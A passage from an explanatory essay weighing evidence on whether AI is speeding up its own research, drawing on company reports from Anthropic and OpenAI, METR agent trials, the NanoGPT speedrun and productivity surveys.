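| 3 times (first stage, the value they use) | 15% | 0.56 |
| 3.5 times (all stages) | 13% | 0.64 |
| 10 times (all stages) | 7% | 1.18 |

With the highest estimate, the same data imply that progress is already accelerating by itself. But the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and it measures the productivity of people, who are only one input to research. By another estimate, researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training a model. If people also account for a third of research effort, making them four times as productive multiplies total effort by only 1.6. Every product in the last column then falls by two-thirds, and the largest becomes 0.39.

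But the feedback is probably getting stronger. Cunningham and colleagues note that moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so an average over 16 points may understate the effect of the latest ones. Two of them call the calibration very loose in a research note from METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

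### Reports from AI companies and outside tests

The most detailed figures come from AI companies' reports about themselves, which outsiders can't easily check. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes a test that the company repeats with every new model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make that code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

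Claude had clearly become much better at a guided search with a quick and reliable test. But the rise from a 3-fold to a 52-fold speedup is not evidence of compounding, because every model starts from the same slow code. Once a company has adopted the faster version, the next model cannot make it 52 times as fast again.

Code that people have already optimised is a harder test. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, 82 improvements made training 33 times as fast. The average improvement was 4.4%, which fits Hanson's view that most growth comes from small steps. The Decoder reports METR's rough estimate that each 1% gain took about 16 hours of human work, or $2,500, and that most of this time went into ideas that failed. At that rate, the whole 33-fold gain would have taken about 5,600 hours.

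METR then gave six AI models an advanced version of the code from March 2026 and up to $10,000 each, enough to pay for about 4% of further improvement at the human rate. The agents made only small contributions. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) starts from the common observation that AI has so far picked the low-hanging fruit, and compares such agents to a robot that helps to pick apples. Such an agent can save people a lot of work once without increasing the rate at which they make the harder improvements.

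Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that Claude wrote most of it, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey of technical workers elsewhere, who reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Both surveys rely on people's own estimates of what they would have done without AI, which nobody observed.

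Writing code faster helps less if people still have to decide what to try. Anthropic tested this kind of judgment on 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had gone in an unhelpful direction. It gave various models the work up to that point and asked each to suggest a next step. Another copy of Claude, which knew how the session had ended, then compared the suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred the best model's suggestion 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The improvement is informative, but the percentages overstate how well the models' judgment compares with researchers' in general, because Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had made a poor choice.

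In a longer project, Claude agents looked for ways to let a weak model supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computation. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

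Agents do less well when they also have to choose their goals. Anthropic reports that Claude still has large gaps in performance when it must use judgment to do this, in both engineering and research. Cunningham and colleagues also cite Trehan and Chopra, whose study of four attempts at autonomous research found weaknesses in both judgment and execution.

OpenAI's figures show that its use of such agents has grown quickly. A chart reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2026) shows the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 by late August. Cunningham and colleagues also cite OpenAI's statement that the share of its research computation used for coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. Both figures measure research inputs. If inputs grow this fast and algorithms improve no faster than before, the estimate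 of λ/β has to come down.

Compounding gains should eventually make AI as a whole improve faster. According to Anthropic, the length of the tasks that models can complete now doubles about every four months, down from every seven. But its three examples do not show a steady acceleration. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 could do four-minute tasks. A year later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could do tasks of about an hour and a half, and a year after that, Claude Opus 4.6 could do 12-hour tasks. Task length grew about 22-fold in the first year and eightfold in the second, even though Claude was writing far more of Anthropic's code by then. Three models are too few to establish a slowdown, and growing budgets contributed in both years.
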